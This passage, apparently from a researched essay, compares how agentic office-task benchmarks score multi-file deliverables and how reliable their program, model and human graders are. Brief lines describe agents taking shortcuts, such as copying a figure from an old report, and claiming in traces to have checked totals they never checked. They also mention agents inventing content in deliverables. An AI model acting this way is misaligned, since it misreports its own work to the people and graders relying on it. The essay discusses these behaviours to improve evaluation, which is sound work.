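The newer source isn't necessarily right, because the email may describe a plan that someone later postponed. The admission log shows three patients in the ward every day from 16 to 24 June, so either the bed stayed open until at least 25 June or the ward used a bed missing from the table. Reaching that conclusion requires combining information from more than one file.

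The inference fails if the agent has already lost P3. The log then appears to show only two patients on those days, which is consistent with the email. After checking the email against the log, the agent would accept the closure and report 51 out of 75, or 68%.

Some of WorkBuddy's hard tasks contain conflicts that the agent can't resolve from the files, and require it to preserve them instead of choosing a side. In the hospital case, the agent might report both percentages and explain that they depend on when the bed closed.

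Real documents produce similar mistakes. One question from Shaik and colleagues required dividing a company's operating cash flow by its *deferred* preneed revenue, money from funeral services sold in advance that the company had not yet counted as income. A model divided the cash flow of $945 million by preneed revenue of $16 billion, rather than the deferred amount of $1.76 billion, and got about 6 cents per dollar instead of 54. One such mistake can lose many marks, because other claims in the reference answer may depend on the same ratio.

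People also confuse similar labels. When three annotators tried a sample of the Treasury questions, their most common mistake was choosing a figure subtly different from the one they needed, such as total public debt securities instead of total interest-bearing public debt.

An agent can also attribute real evidence to the wrong individual. When asked about the user's weekly health habits in HippoCamp, ChatGPT's agent mode found real health records but attributed the routine to the user's pet.

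### How Workspace-Bench scores the links

Most benchmarks infer from the final answer whether an agent connected its files properly. Workspace-Bench tries to measure this directly. A model judge reads the record of the agent's actions, works out which files the agent used and how it related them, and compares the result with the annotators' dependency graph.

The comparison uses two measures for files. *Precision* is the share of the files the agent used that were actually needed, and *recall* is the share of the needed files that it used. The *F1 score* combines them:

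F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high, so an agent can't get a good score by opening every file in the workspace. Tang and colleagues calculate all three measures in the same way for the relations between files.

As an example, suppose a hospital task needs five files: a ward table, an admission log, the current policy, a list of ward nicknames and last month's report. The annotators recorded four relations:

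- The nickname list explains ward names in the log.
- The log refers to wards in the ward table.
- The policy determines which beds in the ward table count.
- Last month's report uses the policy's definition of utilisation.

An agent uses six files for a task that requires five. Four are correct, but the other two are an archived policy, used instead of the current one, and an irrelevant staff rota. Its precision for files is 4/6, or 0.67, its recall is 4/5, or 0.80, and its F1 is 0.73. The agent also identifies four relations, two of which are wrong because they involve the archived policy. Precision and recall for relations are both 2/4, so F1 is 0.50.

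In Workspace-Bench's results, F1 is also much higher for files than for relations. Tang and colleagues conclude that agents find it harder to understand how files relate than to identify which ones matter. That may be true, but part of the gap arises because a relation counts as correct only if both of its files are correct. If an agent finds 80% of the files and its misses fall at random, it will have both files for only about 64% of the relations. The agent in the example understood every relation between the needed files it found but still scored lower on relations than on files.

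The judge also has to reconstruct the graph from the agent's recorded actions, so an agent that links two files correctly may get no credit if those actions don't show the link. A fairer test of linking would count only the relations between files that the agent had found.

Tang and colleagues also grouped their results by the six abilities that the tasks exercise. Most tasks need more than one:

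| Ability | Share of the 388 tasks |
|---|---|
| Exploring the workspace | 67.5% |
| Using files that supply context, such as a policy | 61.3% |
| Combining files that supply the result's content | 54.4% |
| Understanding how the contents of files relate | 43.8% |
| Understanding files of different kinds | 36.1% |
| Tracing lineage | 35.1% |

In most pairings of model and harness, agents scored lowest on understanding files of different kinds and tracing lineage. They did relatively well at exploring the workspace and at combining the files that supply the result's content. For example, GLM-5.1 in the DeepAgent harness met at least 70% of the criteria on nearly half of the exploration tasks, but on only about 30% of the tasks involving different kinds of files.

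These figures come from the 100-task version, which has roughly 35 tasks for each of the two weakest abilities, so one task changes a score by about three points. Both abilities help define the "Hard" label, so their low scores may partly reflect other features of hard tasks.

### What goes wrong after the search

In HippoCamp, Yang and colleagues conclude that most failures happen after an agent has found at least some of the relevant files. On factual questions, an agent using Qwen3 identified the required files more accurately than ChatGPT's agent mode (average F1 of 43.1% against 35.3%), but it answered only 28.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 62.8% for ChatGPT's agent mode.

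Here, too, F1 is an imperfect measure of search. An agent that reads twenty files to confirm an answer found in two will have low precision, even though its search succeeded. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents with low F1 and many correct answers may be relying on what the model learned in training. Extra reading seems at least as likely an explanation, since a model has little chance to memorise a private person's calendar.

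They also identify perception, or interpreting what a file contains, as the most widespread bottleneck. ChatGPT's agent mode had an accuracy of 28.5% on questions tagged as requiring perception, compared with 56.5% for search and 55.8% for reasoning. A question can carry several tags, so these figures aren't separate success rates for each step.

The column headings in this breakdown also appear to be swapped. Yang and colleagues present those three figures as results for *profiling* questions, which are about a user's habits and preferences, but the "profiling" figures closely follow the factual results in the paper's main table. One system, Search-R1, scores 22.1% under "profiling" in the breakdown, but 5.0% on profiling and 25.3% on factual questions in the main table. If so, perception is the weak point on factual questions, and reasoning is the weak point on profiling questions, where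 ChatGPT's agent mode scores 33.8% for reasoning, 49.1% for search and 55.5% for perception.

Agents often make mistakes even when they have the right files. On the Treasury questions, agents that received exactly the right pages, already converted to clean text, still got about 40% of the answers wrong. Most of those errors came from rounding too early or using the wrong formula. On Workspace-Bench, some agents similarly score well on both files and relations but meet relatively few criteria. Tang and colleagues attribute this largely to poor use of the files the agents had already found.

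## How a rubric turns deliverables into a score

On Workspace-Bench, some agents find the right files but meet few of the rubric's criteria. How bad that result is depends on what the criteria cover and how the benchmark combines them into a score. An agent that meets 22 of 25 criteria scores 88% under a common rule that counts the share met, but 0% under another common rule that requires meeting all of them.

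### Writing a checkable criterion

Suppose the rubric for the hospital workbook contains the question "Is the calculation correct?" One grader might check that the formulas run without errors, another might recompute a few rows, and a third might decide that the total looks plausible. Tang and colleagues avoid this inconsistency by rewriting such questions to state the expected value. For the small version of the hospital task, the question could become "Does the summary sheet give North Medical's bed utilisation for June as 80.0%?" The grader then only has to find the figure for that ward and month on the summary sheet and compare it with 80.0%.

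A wrong percentage can have several causes, so a careful author would also add criteria for the steps behind it, such as 72 occupied bed-days and 90 available ones. An agent that counts the closed bed as available gets 72 occupied bed-days, 120 available ones and 60.0%, which meets one criterion out of three. An agent that leaves out the patient recorded under "Ward N" gets 51, 90 and 56.7%, which also meets one, but the failed criteria show where each agent went wrong. The drawback of the extra criteria is that a single mistake now loses two marks.

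*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has 130 tasks from 35 occupations, with an average of 35.6 criteria per task. Each criterion must be self-contained (a grader needs no other context to judge it), binary, objective (a grader can verify or recompute it) and unambiguous. Li, Feng and colleagues found that ambiguity was the main reason different model judges disagreed about the same answer.

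Even when a rubric states the correct value, graders can disagree about rounding. Tang and colleagues tell their judge to accept minor deviations, such as one or two decimal places, unless a criterion demands exact precision. That instruction doesn't make clear whether 80.4% is close enough when the right answer is 80.0%.

### What the criteria cover

Workspace-Bench has between 6 and 30 criteria per task, of three kinds:

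| Kind | Share of criteria | What it covers | Possible example from the hospital task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 54.8% | Whether the output is correct and complete | North Medical's utilisation is 80.0% |
| Foundation | 25.0% | Basics such as the file's name, format and location | The output is an .xlsx file in the requested folder |
| Process | 20.2% | Whether the agent worked in a sound way | The agent read the bed-status policy before counting beds |

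Foundation and process criteria make up 45.2% of the total, and an agent could in principle meet all of them while getting none of the content right. This is unlikely in practice, because an agent that skips the policy will usually get the percentage wrong too. But two agents with the same score can still differ considerably in how much of their content is correct.

Process criteria can also catch shortcuts, such as copying 80.0% from an old report, because the judge sees the record of the agent's actions as well as the workbook.

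When a task has several deliverables, the rubric also needs criteria for whether they agree. If the hospital wants a written report to go with the workbook, a checker can compare the utilisation figures in the two files directly, or look for the correct figure, 80.0%, in each file separately. If both files give 60.0%, the agent passes the direct comparison but fails both separate checks. If the workbook gives 80.0% and the report gives 60.0%, the agent fails the direct comparison and one separate check. A rubric with only the separate checks would therefore give a higher score to the agent whose files contradict each other. Using both types of check helps distinguish a wrong calculation from a failure to carry a figure across, which is a distinctive risk of multi-file work. The programs that grade EvoCowork and WorkBuddy check consistency between files.

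Other criteria cover content that the agent should have left alone. If the request is to update one ward, a program can compare the submitted workbook with the original and look for changes to any other sheet. DocOps relies on checks like this. But with five criteria for the requested change and ten for protected content, an untouched workbook would score 67%. To guard against this, WorkBuddy limits the score of an untouched workspace.

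A benchmark can deduct marks for damage. *PPT-Eval*, a set of 120 PowerPoint tasks, gives partial credit for intermediate steps and penalises unnecessary changes and poor appearance. In EvoCowork's spreadsheet tasks, penalties can make an agent's average score negative. Liu and colleagues report that GLM 5.3 in the OpenCode harness averaged −4.25 out of 100 on the 12 Expert tasks.

### Missing and misnamed files

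In Harvey LAB, a benchmark of 1,250 legal tasks from the legal AI company Harvey, each criterion belongs to a particular deliverable file (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026, *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*). Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, used 160 of the tasks to test a method for improving harnesses. In their runs, an agent that leaves out a deliverable fails every criterion for that file.

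For example, a task might have 30 criteria for a memo and 10 for a spreadsheet. An agent that writes a perfect memo and no spreadsheet scores 30 out of 40, or 75%. If the grader left out the spreadsheet criteria because there was no spreadsheet to check, the same agent would score 100%.

A grader may count a file as missing because of its name. Workspace-Bench's judge searches the output folder and accepts suitable content despite small differences in the filename. Harvey's own grader also allows approximate matches, but Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) describes an independent version of the benchmark that requires the exact filename. A typo in a filename could therefore make an agent fail one foundation criterion on Workspace-Bench, but every criterion for that file on Harvey LAB-AA.

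### Counting criteria or counting tasks

Tang and colleagues report two main scores. The *criterion pass rate* is the share of all criteria that the agent met:

Criterion pass rate = N_passed / N_total

Here, N_total is the number of criteria across all the tasks, and N_passed is the number that the agent met.

The *task completion rate* is the share of tasks on which the agent met enough of the criteria:

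TCR@p = (1 / |T|) × Σᵢ 1[sᵢ ≥ p]

T is the set of tasks, and |T| is the number of tasks. sᵢ is the share of criteria that the agent met on task i, and p is the share needed to pass. The expression 1[sᵢ ≥ p] equals 1 if the agent passed task i and 0 if it didn't, so the sum (Σᵢ) counts the tasks passed.

On the product-strategy task, the best result met 22 of 25 criteria (88%), which passes at a threshold of 80% but fails if the agent must meet every criterion. Eight of the 28 pairings of model and harness pass at 80%.

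Tang and colleagues use a threshold of 80% to illustrate their definition, but their detailed results use 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 100%. These are some of the results on the 100-task version:

| Model and harness | Criterion pass rate | Tasks with at least 50% met | Tasks with at least 70% met | Tasks with at least 90% met | Tasks with all met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1, DeepAgent | 61.0% | 63 | 45 | 29 | 16 |
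| Kimi-2.5, Hermes | 49.1% | 52 | 31 | 20 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4, Hermes | 44.3% | 47 | 28 | 15 | 8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7, Codex | 42.7% | 41 | 31 | 18 | 16 |

GLM-5.1 met far more of the criteria than MiniMax-M2.7, but each fully completed 16 tasks. GLM-5.1's advantage lies entirely in tasks that still needed some work. That would be more valuable to someone who planned to finish the work themselves than to someone who wanted to use the result as it was. GPT-5.4 met slightly more of the criteria than MiniMax-M2.7 but fully completed only half as many tasks. The Workspace-Bench project site lists reading too much into either measure alone as a possible failure of its evaluation.

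### Pooling criteria or averaging tasks

The criterion pass rate pools the criteria from all tasks, so tasks with long rubrics count for more. Suppose an agent meets all 6 criteria on one task and 12 of 30 on another. Pooling gives 18 out of 36, or 50%. Averaging the two task scores, 100% and 40%, would instead give 70%.

Workspace-Bench pools the criteria from all its tasks, so the task with the longest rubric counts five times as much as the task with the shortest. Xia and colleagues also pool the criteria in their Harvey LAB runs, where rubrics have 20 to 100 criteria. JobBench, EvoCowork and WorkBuddy give tasks equal weight, though EvoCowork first averages within each of its four sets of 60 tasks.

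Pooling gives more weight to tasks with longer rubrics, which makes sense if those tasks are larger. But a rubric's length also depends on how finely its author divides the requirements. Splitting one criterion on utilisation in ten wards into ten criteria would give the task more weight without adding any work. Averaging by task avoids this, but makes a five-minute correction count as much as a full market strategy. If multi-file tasks have longer rubrics than single-file tasks and agents do worse on them, pooling will give a lower overall score than averaging by task.

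### Weighting the criteria

Workspace-Bench weights every criterion within a task equally, so the right filename counts as much as the right conclusion. Equal weights are simple and hard to manipulate, but few managers would grade work this way. Harbor, a toolkit for running and grading agent tasks, gives each criterion a weight of 1 unless the author chooses another.

JobBench uses weights and also links related criteria. Its authors group the criteria into chains that follow an expert's reasoning, and the agent earns a chain's weight only if it meets every criterion in that chain. (They call each chain a "rubric".) The score for task t is:

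s_t = Σᵣ wᵣzᵣ / Σᵣ wᵣ

wᵣ is the weight of chain r, and zᵣ is 1 if the agent met all of the chain's criteria and 0 otherwise. The benchmark score is the average of s_t over all tasks.

The hospital task could have three chains:

| Chain | Criteria | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| North Medical | Excludes the closed bed; uses 90 available bed-days; reports 80.0% | 5 |
| Harbour | Uses 60 available bed-days; reports 40.0% | 3 |
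| Presentation | Uses the requested filename; includes two sheets | 2 |

An agent that leaves out the "Ward N" patient reports 56.7% for North Medical but gets everything else right. It meets six of the seven criteria, or 86%. Under JobBench's rule, it gets no points for the North Medical chain and scores 5 out of 10, or 50%. The rule prevents an agent from earning points for the early steps of an argument when the conclusion is wrong. JobBench's best reported score, 45.9 for Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, is therefore neither the share of criteria met nor the share of tasks completed.

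### Blending programs and judges

Programs can check whether a cell contains 80.0%, but not whether a report explains the figure clearly. WorkBuddy's Office tasks therefore combine rule checks with criteria for a model judge. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* gives these formulas for one attempt at a task:

R = P / N

J = (b₁ + b₂ + … + b_K) / K

S = wR + (1 − w)J

R is the rule score, N is the number of rule checks, and P is the number the agent passed. J is the judge score, and K is the number of judged criteria. Each b is 1 if the judge finds that the agent met the corresponding criterion and 0 if not. S is the combined score, and w is the weight of the rule checks. The benchmark's team sets w separately for each task, between 0.70 and 0.95.

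Suppose an agent passes 17 of 20 rule checks and meets 2 of 5 judged criteria. Its rule score R is 0.85 and its judged score J is 0.40. The combined score is 80.5% with a rule weight of 0.90, but 71.5% with a rule weight of 0.70.

The value of a criterion also depends on how many others share its part of the score. Each rule check is worth w/N, and each judged criterion is worth (1 − w)/K. In this example, with a rule weight of 0.70, a rule check is worth 3.5 points and a judged criterion is worth 6. A high rule weight limits the total effect of the judge's mistakes, but one mistake can still change the score by more than a failed rule check does.

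The team averages the scores of all available attempts at each task, then averages across tasks. If the judge fails on one criterion for technical reasons, that criterion scores zero. If every call to the judge fails, or the material is too long for it to read, the team excludes the attempt from the average. The excluded attempts are probably not a random sample, because long deliverables are more likely to exceed the limit. Xia and colleagues are stricter in APEX-Agents, a benchmark of 480 professional tasks. They count an attempt lost to an infrastructure fault as a failure, so that a harness cannot raise its score by crashing on hard tasks.

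EvoCowork blends a score for the contents of the files with one for their appearance:

r = 0.7 × r_det + 0.3 × r_vis

Here, r is the task score. The artifact score, r_det, comes from programs that check content, editable structure, formulas and agreement between files. The visual score, r_vis, comes from a model that judges qualities such as spacing and balance. Tasks with presentations or PDFs that need visual judgement blend the two scores, while document and spreadsheet tasks use the artifact score alone.

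A presentation with an artifact score of 0.50 and a visual score of 0.90 therefore gets 0.62, while a Word report with the same artifact score gets 0.50. This rule may explain part of any difference in scores between formats. Liu and colleagues also point out that their results are average scores, so a result of 30 doesn't mean the agent solved 30% of the tasks.

### Partial credit or all-or-nothing

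Harvey LAB marks a task as complete only if the agent meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues defend this with the example of a report on a company acquisition that identifies eight of ten risks. They call such a report "materially incomplete" rather than 80% useful, because a missed risk could change the terms of the deal or emerge after it closes.

One of their tasks shows how partial credit can hide such an omission. The agent must review a set of contracts for clauses that take effect when a company changes hands. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues, with four to nine criteria per issue. An agent that misses one issue entirely but meets every other criterion still scores between 84% and 93%, even though a lawyer who relied on its review would not know about the missing issue.

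The all-or-nothing rule has the opposite problem. Harvey's criteria also cover formatting choices, so a memo could score zero over a detail that a lawyer would correct in a minute, the same score as a memo that missed all nine issues.

On the benchmark's 120 private tasks, the share of criteria a model meets can be far higher than the share of tasks it completes. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), the leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3% of the criteria and completed 27.1% of the tasks. The order of the models also depends on the measure. Qwen 4 Max met slightly more of the criteria than Muse Ember (95.7% against 95.5%) but completed fewer tasks (21.3% against 25.0%). In Artificial Analysis's version from July, which used a different harness and judge, Claude Fable 5 led, meeting 93.6% of the criteria and completing 14.2% of the tasks. Thirteen of the 28 models completed no tasks, so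 they all tied at zero on the all-or-nothing score.

Some of the gap comes from the length of the rubrics. Harvey LAB has about 60 criteria per task. If an agent had an independent 96.3% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all 60 only about 10% of the time (0.963⁶⁰). With 19 criteria, the average in Workspace-Bench, it would meet them all about 49% of the time. Gemini 4 Argon's actual completion rate of 27% is higher, probably because its failures cluster on certain tasks.

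An all-or-nothing score is therefore hard to compare across benchmarks, or between single-file and multi-file tasks. Suppose a second deliverable doubles a rubric from 30 criteria to 60. If the agent still has a 96.3% chance of meeting each criterion, its completion rate falls from about 32% to 10%. That drop would matter to a user who needs both files to be flawless, but it wouldn't show that the agent had trouble combining files.

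Faults in the rubric also distort the score more under all-or-nothing scoring. Harvey removed 17 unsolvable criteria from the private tasks before the November results. If those tasks have about 60 criteria each, the 17 were about 0.2% of the total and would hardly affect a criterion pass rate. But if each was in a different task, they would have made 17 of the 120 tasks impossible to complete.

The better measure depends on who needs it. Partial credit can show a developer whether a change to a harness brought a small improvement. Xia and colleagues use the share of criteria met in this way, and their method raised it from 89.4% to 90.5% on the Harvey LAB tasks it learned from. Grupen and colleagues also suggest training agents on results for individual criteria, although their headline score gives no partial credit. Someone deciding whether to use a deliverable without checking it needs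 a measure closer to all-or-nothing.

Some scoring rules fall between the two. Harbor lets an author mark some criteria as optional and require all the others. WorkBuddy's web-development tasks have *fatal* items, any one of which sets the score to zero. If the agent passes those, the score is:

r = max(0, 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ)

Each pᵢ is the penalty for one failed item (0.1, 0.2 or 0.3), and max prevents the score from going below zero. An agent that fails two items worth 0.1 and one worth 0.3 scores 0.5. In the hospital workbook, a wrong utilisation figure could be fatal, while an untidy heading could lose the agent 0.1. This seems closer to how a manager would judge the work than either extreme, but the rubric's author still has to decide which mistakes are fatal.

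### Omitted requirements and unexpected answers

A deliverable can meet every criterion and still be unusable, because a rubric covers only what its author thought to include. A memo could identify all nine legal issues and also describe a contract clause that doesn't exist. Unless a criterion covers invented content, the memo still gets full marks.

Thomson Reuters (2026), which sells legal AI products, argues that scores built only from yes-or-no criteria can hide problems, such as an answer that cites a real legal authority for a claim the authority doesn't support. A yes-or-no criterion could catch that error by checking whether the authority supports the claim, but a rubric's author can't write a criterion for every false statement an agent might make.

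Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1* adds a general check for this problem. A task scores zero if the deliverable contains any material hallucination (an invented or unsupported statement that matters to the work), even if the agent met every criterion. This covers mistakes the rubric's author didn't foresee, but someone still has to decide which hallucinations are material.

Rubrics can also penalize good work. Suppose the criterion for North Medical accepts only 80.0%. An agent that reports both 80% and 96% because the bed closure is disputed could fail, even though its answer would be more useful to the hospital than a single unexplained figure. Process criteria carry a similar risk because an agent may reach the right answer by a sound method that the rubric's author didn't expect.

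Li and colleagues test whether their criteria are achievable by running several agents on each task. They keep a task only if the agents, between them, passed more than 90% of its criteria at least once. Across the finished benchmark, the agents passed 95.4% of the criteria at least once. This is good evidence that most of the criteria can be met, but it doesn't show that one deliverable could meet them all, because the successes may come from different attempts and two criteria could conflict. The test also can't detect when the rubric wrongly rejects a valid answer, since it records that answer as a failure. GDPval avoids a fixed list of requirements by comparing each deliverable with a human expert's, so an unexpected answer can still win if the grader prefers it.

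## Who checks the deliverables, and how often they are wrong

If a rubric specifies that North Medical's bed utilisation should be 80.0%, a checker has to open the workbook and compare the figure. The checker may be a program, a language model, another agent or a person, depending on the benchmark. All of them make mistakes, so a score reflects the checker's errors as well as those of the agent being tested.

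### Programs that inspect native files

DocOps uses only programs to check deliverables. Each of its 210 tasks has its own checker, which opens the submitted file with a software library for that format. Some tests cover structure that may not show on screen, such as whether a heading has a real heading style. Others look for key words that a correct answer should contain, so the agent can phrase the rest freely. The checker also confirms that protected content hasn't changed.

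In one spreadsheet task, the agent has to total costs by category. The checker confirms that the cells contain formulas, looks for a function that adds up matching rows (SUMIF or SUMPRODUCT), and compares the results with the expected totals. It correctly fails an agent that types in the right number, but it would probably also fail one that gets the same total by combining SUM and FILTER, because it looks for particular function names.

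A program like this costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time, but writing one for each task is expensive. The program also misses anything its author didn't think to test. For example, it could pass a paragraph that contains all the right keywords but draws the wrong conclusion.

Jiang and colleagues tested their checkers in two ways. In the first, a PhD candidate in computer science judged whether each of 128 submissions should pass. The checkers' results matched these judgments on 122 submissions (95.3%). They wrongly passed three submissions and wrongly failed three, so the errors did not change the overall pass rate. One of the wrongly passed submissions had put the slides in the right order but changed the presentation's dimensions. One of the wrongly failed submissions had correctly removed a blank page, but the checker required page breaks to be stored in a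 particular way.

With 128 cases, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 90% to 98%. Only one auditor checked the cases, so some of the six disagreements could be the auditor's mistakes.

For the second test, the team took 36 correct submissions and planted five different faults in copies of each:

| Planted fault | Caught |
|---|---|
| Error in the requested content | 35 of 36 |
| Damaged native structure | 33 of 36 |
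| Change to protected content | 34 of 36 |
| Output file deleted | 36 of 36 |
| File made unreadable | 36 of 36 |

The checkers caught 174 of the 180 faults (96.7%). Almost any checker would notice a missing or unreadable file, and without those two rows the rate is 102 of 108 (94.4%). This test can't identify wrongly failed submissions, such as valid but unusual solutions, because it only measures whether checkers catch faults.

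EvoCowork's programs award partial credit, so an empty folder can earn points for leaving the input files unchanged. It earns 5 to 20 points out of 100 on the affected spreadsheet tasks and usually 10 on the document tasks. In a separate check on seven spreadsheet tasks, Liu and colleagues replaced the required formulas with typed-in numbers, and the submissions still scored 75 to 79. DocOps would fail such a workbook outright, though neither treatment is obviously wrong.

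*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), another benchmark of office tasks, reduces the work of writing checkers by having coding agents turn a rubric into a program. Experts revise the rubric beforehand and inspect the program afterwards. The team then compares the program's scores with the experts' on each criterion and resolves the differences. This should catch many over-specific tests, but a program adjusted to match experts on one set of submissions may agree with them less often on new ones.

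### Model judges shown fixed evidence

WorkBuddy's Office tasks use a model judge for qualities that programs can't easily test, such as clarity. After the agent finishes, software extracts fixed evidence from the workspace. For each criterion, the judge receives the request, all the rule-check results and only the evidence named for that criterion. It can't explore the workspace or change the rule-check results.

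Fixed evidence keeps the judge's material short and the same for every agent, but the judge can't check anything the extraction left out. If an agent puts a warning about the disputed bed closure in a cell comment and the software extracts only cell values, the judge will report no warning. The rule-check results could also influence the judge, since a model given ten failed checks may rate the writing lower.

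The judge works mainly from text, and *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* states that its Office grading doesn't require judging page layout. EvoCowork grades layout by showing rendered presentations and PDFs to a model that can interpret images. That model can detect overlapping text boxes, but it can't determine from an image whether a chart is editable.

### Agent judges that open files

Workspace-Bench uses an agent judge, which can search folders, run code and convert files to images. The judge receives the deliverables, the original inputs, the rubric and a record of the tested agent's actions (the *trace*), which it needs for the process criteria.

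The judge has to record which files it inspected and what it found, and must fail a criterion if it can't find enough evidence. This discourages guessing, but a failed search counts against the agent. The judge faces the same file-reading problems as the agent it is grading. If its conversion script drops speaker notes, it will fail an agent that put the required caveat in them.

Traces can also mislead a judge. An agent may write "I have checked the totals" without checking them, and a careless judge may accept the statement as evidence.

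An agent judge usually needs many steps per task, so it costs more than a single model call. WorkBuddy's web-development tasks use agent judges only for criteria that require operating the finished page. Agent judges grade 48 of the 786 items, ordinary model judges grade 676, and rule checks cover the other 62.

Tang and colleagues used one model, Seed-2.0-Lite, to judge all their results, and they don't report how often its verdicts agree with a person's. Experts cross-checked the rubrics, but that doesn't show whether the judge applies them correctly. The published scores may well be sound, but the judge's error rate is unknown.

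### Human experts

Human reviewers can open a deliverable in the program its user would use, and they can recognise a good answer that the rubric's author didn't expect. They are less suited to checking hidden structure, because few will click on every total in a spreadsheet to see whether it contains a formula.

Liu and colleagues had people audit EvoCowork's automatic scores. They sampled 240 of 1,440 submissions, 60 for each kind of task, with equal numbers from each difficulty level. Each kind of task had a panel of three people with professional experience in the relevant software. Two of them rated each submission independently, and the third settled disagreements. The raters didn't know which harness had produced the files or what score the checker had given.

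The raters agreed closely with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was between 0.969 and 0.994. The automatic scores were further from the human ones:

| Task type | Average difference from human score (points out of 100) | Checkers that gave an empty folder exactly zero |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 3.8 | 27 of 60 |
| Cross-office | 7.4 | 60 of 60 |
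| Documents | 8.5 | 53 of 60 |
| Presentations | 9.6 | 60 of 60 |

The spreadsheet checkers did worst on empty folders but matched people's judgments most closely on real submissions. An empty folder is a rare and extreme case, so a checker can handle it badly and still grade ordinary workbooks well. The visual judge might explain some of the error on presentations, but not on documents, which only programs grade. The error on cross-office tasks is within the range for single formats, so the audit provides no evidence that the checkers are unusually unreliable on multi-file tasks.

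These are average differences for individual submissions, and their effect on a benchmark score depends on whether the errors go in the same direction. If the presentation errors were random, they would largely cancel over 60 tasks and typically shift the average by only one or two points. If they all went the same way, the average would be wrong by the full 9.6 points. Liu and colleagues report the size of the errors but not their direction.

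High agreement among raters also doesn't show that a rubric is good, because EvoCowork's raters all used the same one. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) had people write their own rubrics and grade answers to business cases independently. The correlation between their scores and the automatic ones was only 0.54 (1 would mean that both ranked the answers identically), which was close to the agreement among the human graders. Yet when the graders reviewed the automatic grading, they called 96% of it acceptable or mainly acceptable. Having graders approve an existing score is evidently a much weaker test than having them score the answer independently.

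The main drawback of human grading is the time it takes. In a study of model judges described below, people spent about 500 hours labeling 2,458 criteria, or 12 minutes per criterion, including a second opinion on each. Grading the 28 pairings of model and harness on the 100-task version of Workspace-Bench requires about 53,000 verdicts, which would take people roughly 11,000 hours at the same rate.

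### RuVerBench: testing the judges

The most detailed evidence on model judges comes from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 cases, 1,615 on research reports and 843 on traces of coding agents. Each case consists of an AI system's output, one criterion and a human judgment of whether the output meets it.

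Hired annotators and an internal group each labelled every case. Their labels agreed in 90.4% of cases, and the team re-examined the rest to settle the final labels.

Of the 843 criteria for coding traces, 698 were met, so a judge that always answered "yes" would be right 83% of the time. Peng and colleagues therefore use *balanced accuracy*, the average of the judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones. Always answering "yes" scores 50% on this measure. They calculate balanced accuracy for each category of criterion and average the results.

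| | Research reports | Coding traces |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens (words or parts of words) | 7,100 | 49,400 |
| Best model judge | 94.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 89.4% (GPT-5.4) |
| Hired annotators | 95.4% | 94.8% |
| Internal annotators | 93.6% | 86.2% |
| Average of the two human groups | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judges are therefore about as accurate as the average of the two human groups. The comparison probably favours the humans slightly, because the final labels come from their work. If both groups made the same mistake, it became the "correct" label, and a model that answered correctly was marked wrong.

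RuVerBench contains no office files, so its results may not carry over to workbooks and presentations. Judges could be less accurate on office tasks because they may have to open and compare several formats. They could also be more accurate, because an agent judge can recalculate a total, while the judges in RuVerBench only read text. Peng and colleagues also removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, and a benchmark in actual use may still contain such criteria.

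The judges made two main kinds of mistake. The first was accepting partial evidence. One criterion required a table row to give a study's title and two other details, but a judge passed a row that gave different information about the study. The second was adding requirements. Another judge failed an answer that described a suitable software filter because the answer didn't explicitly call the filter necessary. In a hospital report, a judge making these mistakes could pass a summary that omits one ward, or fail a correct figure because it lacks an explanation nobody asked for.

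Seed 2.0 Pro scored 91.3% on research reports but only 78.7% on coding traces. Workspace-Bench's judge, Seed-2.0-Lite, is from the same family but wasn't in the study. It could score higher or lower, but the result is a reason to want a human check on Workspace-Bench.

#### Several criteria at once

Checking one criterion at a time takes a lot of compute, because the judge has to reread the same material each time. Peng and colleagues tested six judges with several criteria per call on a fifth of the cases. On research reports, the effects were small and mixed. On coding traces, every judge became less accurate with four or five criteria per call. Seed 2.0 Pro lost 15.7 points with four and 25.8 with five.

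Workspace-Bench's judge receives a task's whole rubric, which has 19 criteria on average. The judge can return to the files between criteria, so the loss may be much smaller than in RuVerBench. Tang and colleagues could check this by grading a sample of deliverables both ways.

#### Asking more than once

A benchmark can also run the same judge several times and take the majority verdict. If each run is right with probability p and the errors are independent, the majority of three is right with probability:

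p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Taking the majority of three votes reduces a judge's occasional errors but increases the errors it makes consistently. If the judge gets a criterion right 90% of the time, voting raises its accuracy to 97.2%, but if it gets a criterion right only 30% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy to 21.6%.

In RuVerBench, most of the gain from repeated voting came from the first three to five votes. Five votes improved results by as much as 1.1 points on research reports and 4.3 on coding traces. But GPT-OSS-120B did 3.6 points worse on coding traces with nine votes than with one. Its individual votes were usually wrong on about a fifth of the coding criteria, and adding votes made it get those criteria wrong more consistently.

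Judges built on different models should correct one another better than judges built on the same model. The mistakes of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding traces. Unrelated mistakes would overlap even less, though, so some criteria are probably hard for all three.

### How mistakes change the scores

Suppose an agent truly meets a share t of the criteria. The judge recognises a share a of the met criteria and a share b of the unmet ones. The score it reports will on average be:

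reported score = a × t + (1 − b) × (1 − t)

The first term is the credit the agent deserves and receives. The second is credit for criteria it didn't meet. Here are three judges with the same balanced accuracy of 90%:

| Judge | Met criteria recognised | Unmet criteria recognised | Reported score if the truth is 90% | Reported score if the truth is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 90% | 90% | 82% | 58% |
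| Strict | 85% | 95% | 77% | 53% |
| Lenient | 95% | 85% | 87% | 63% |

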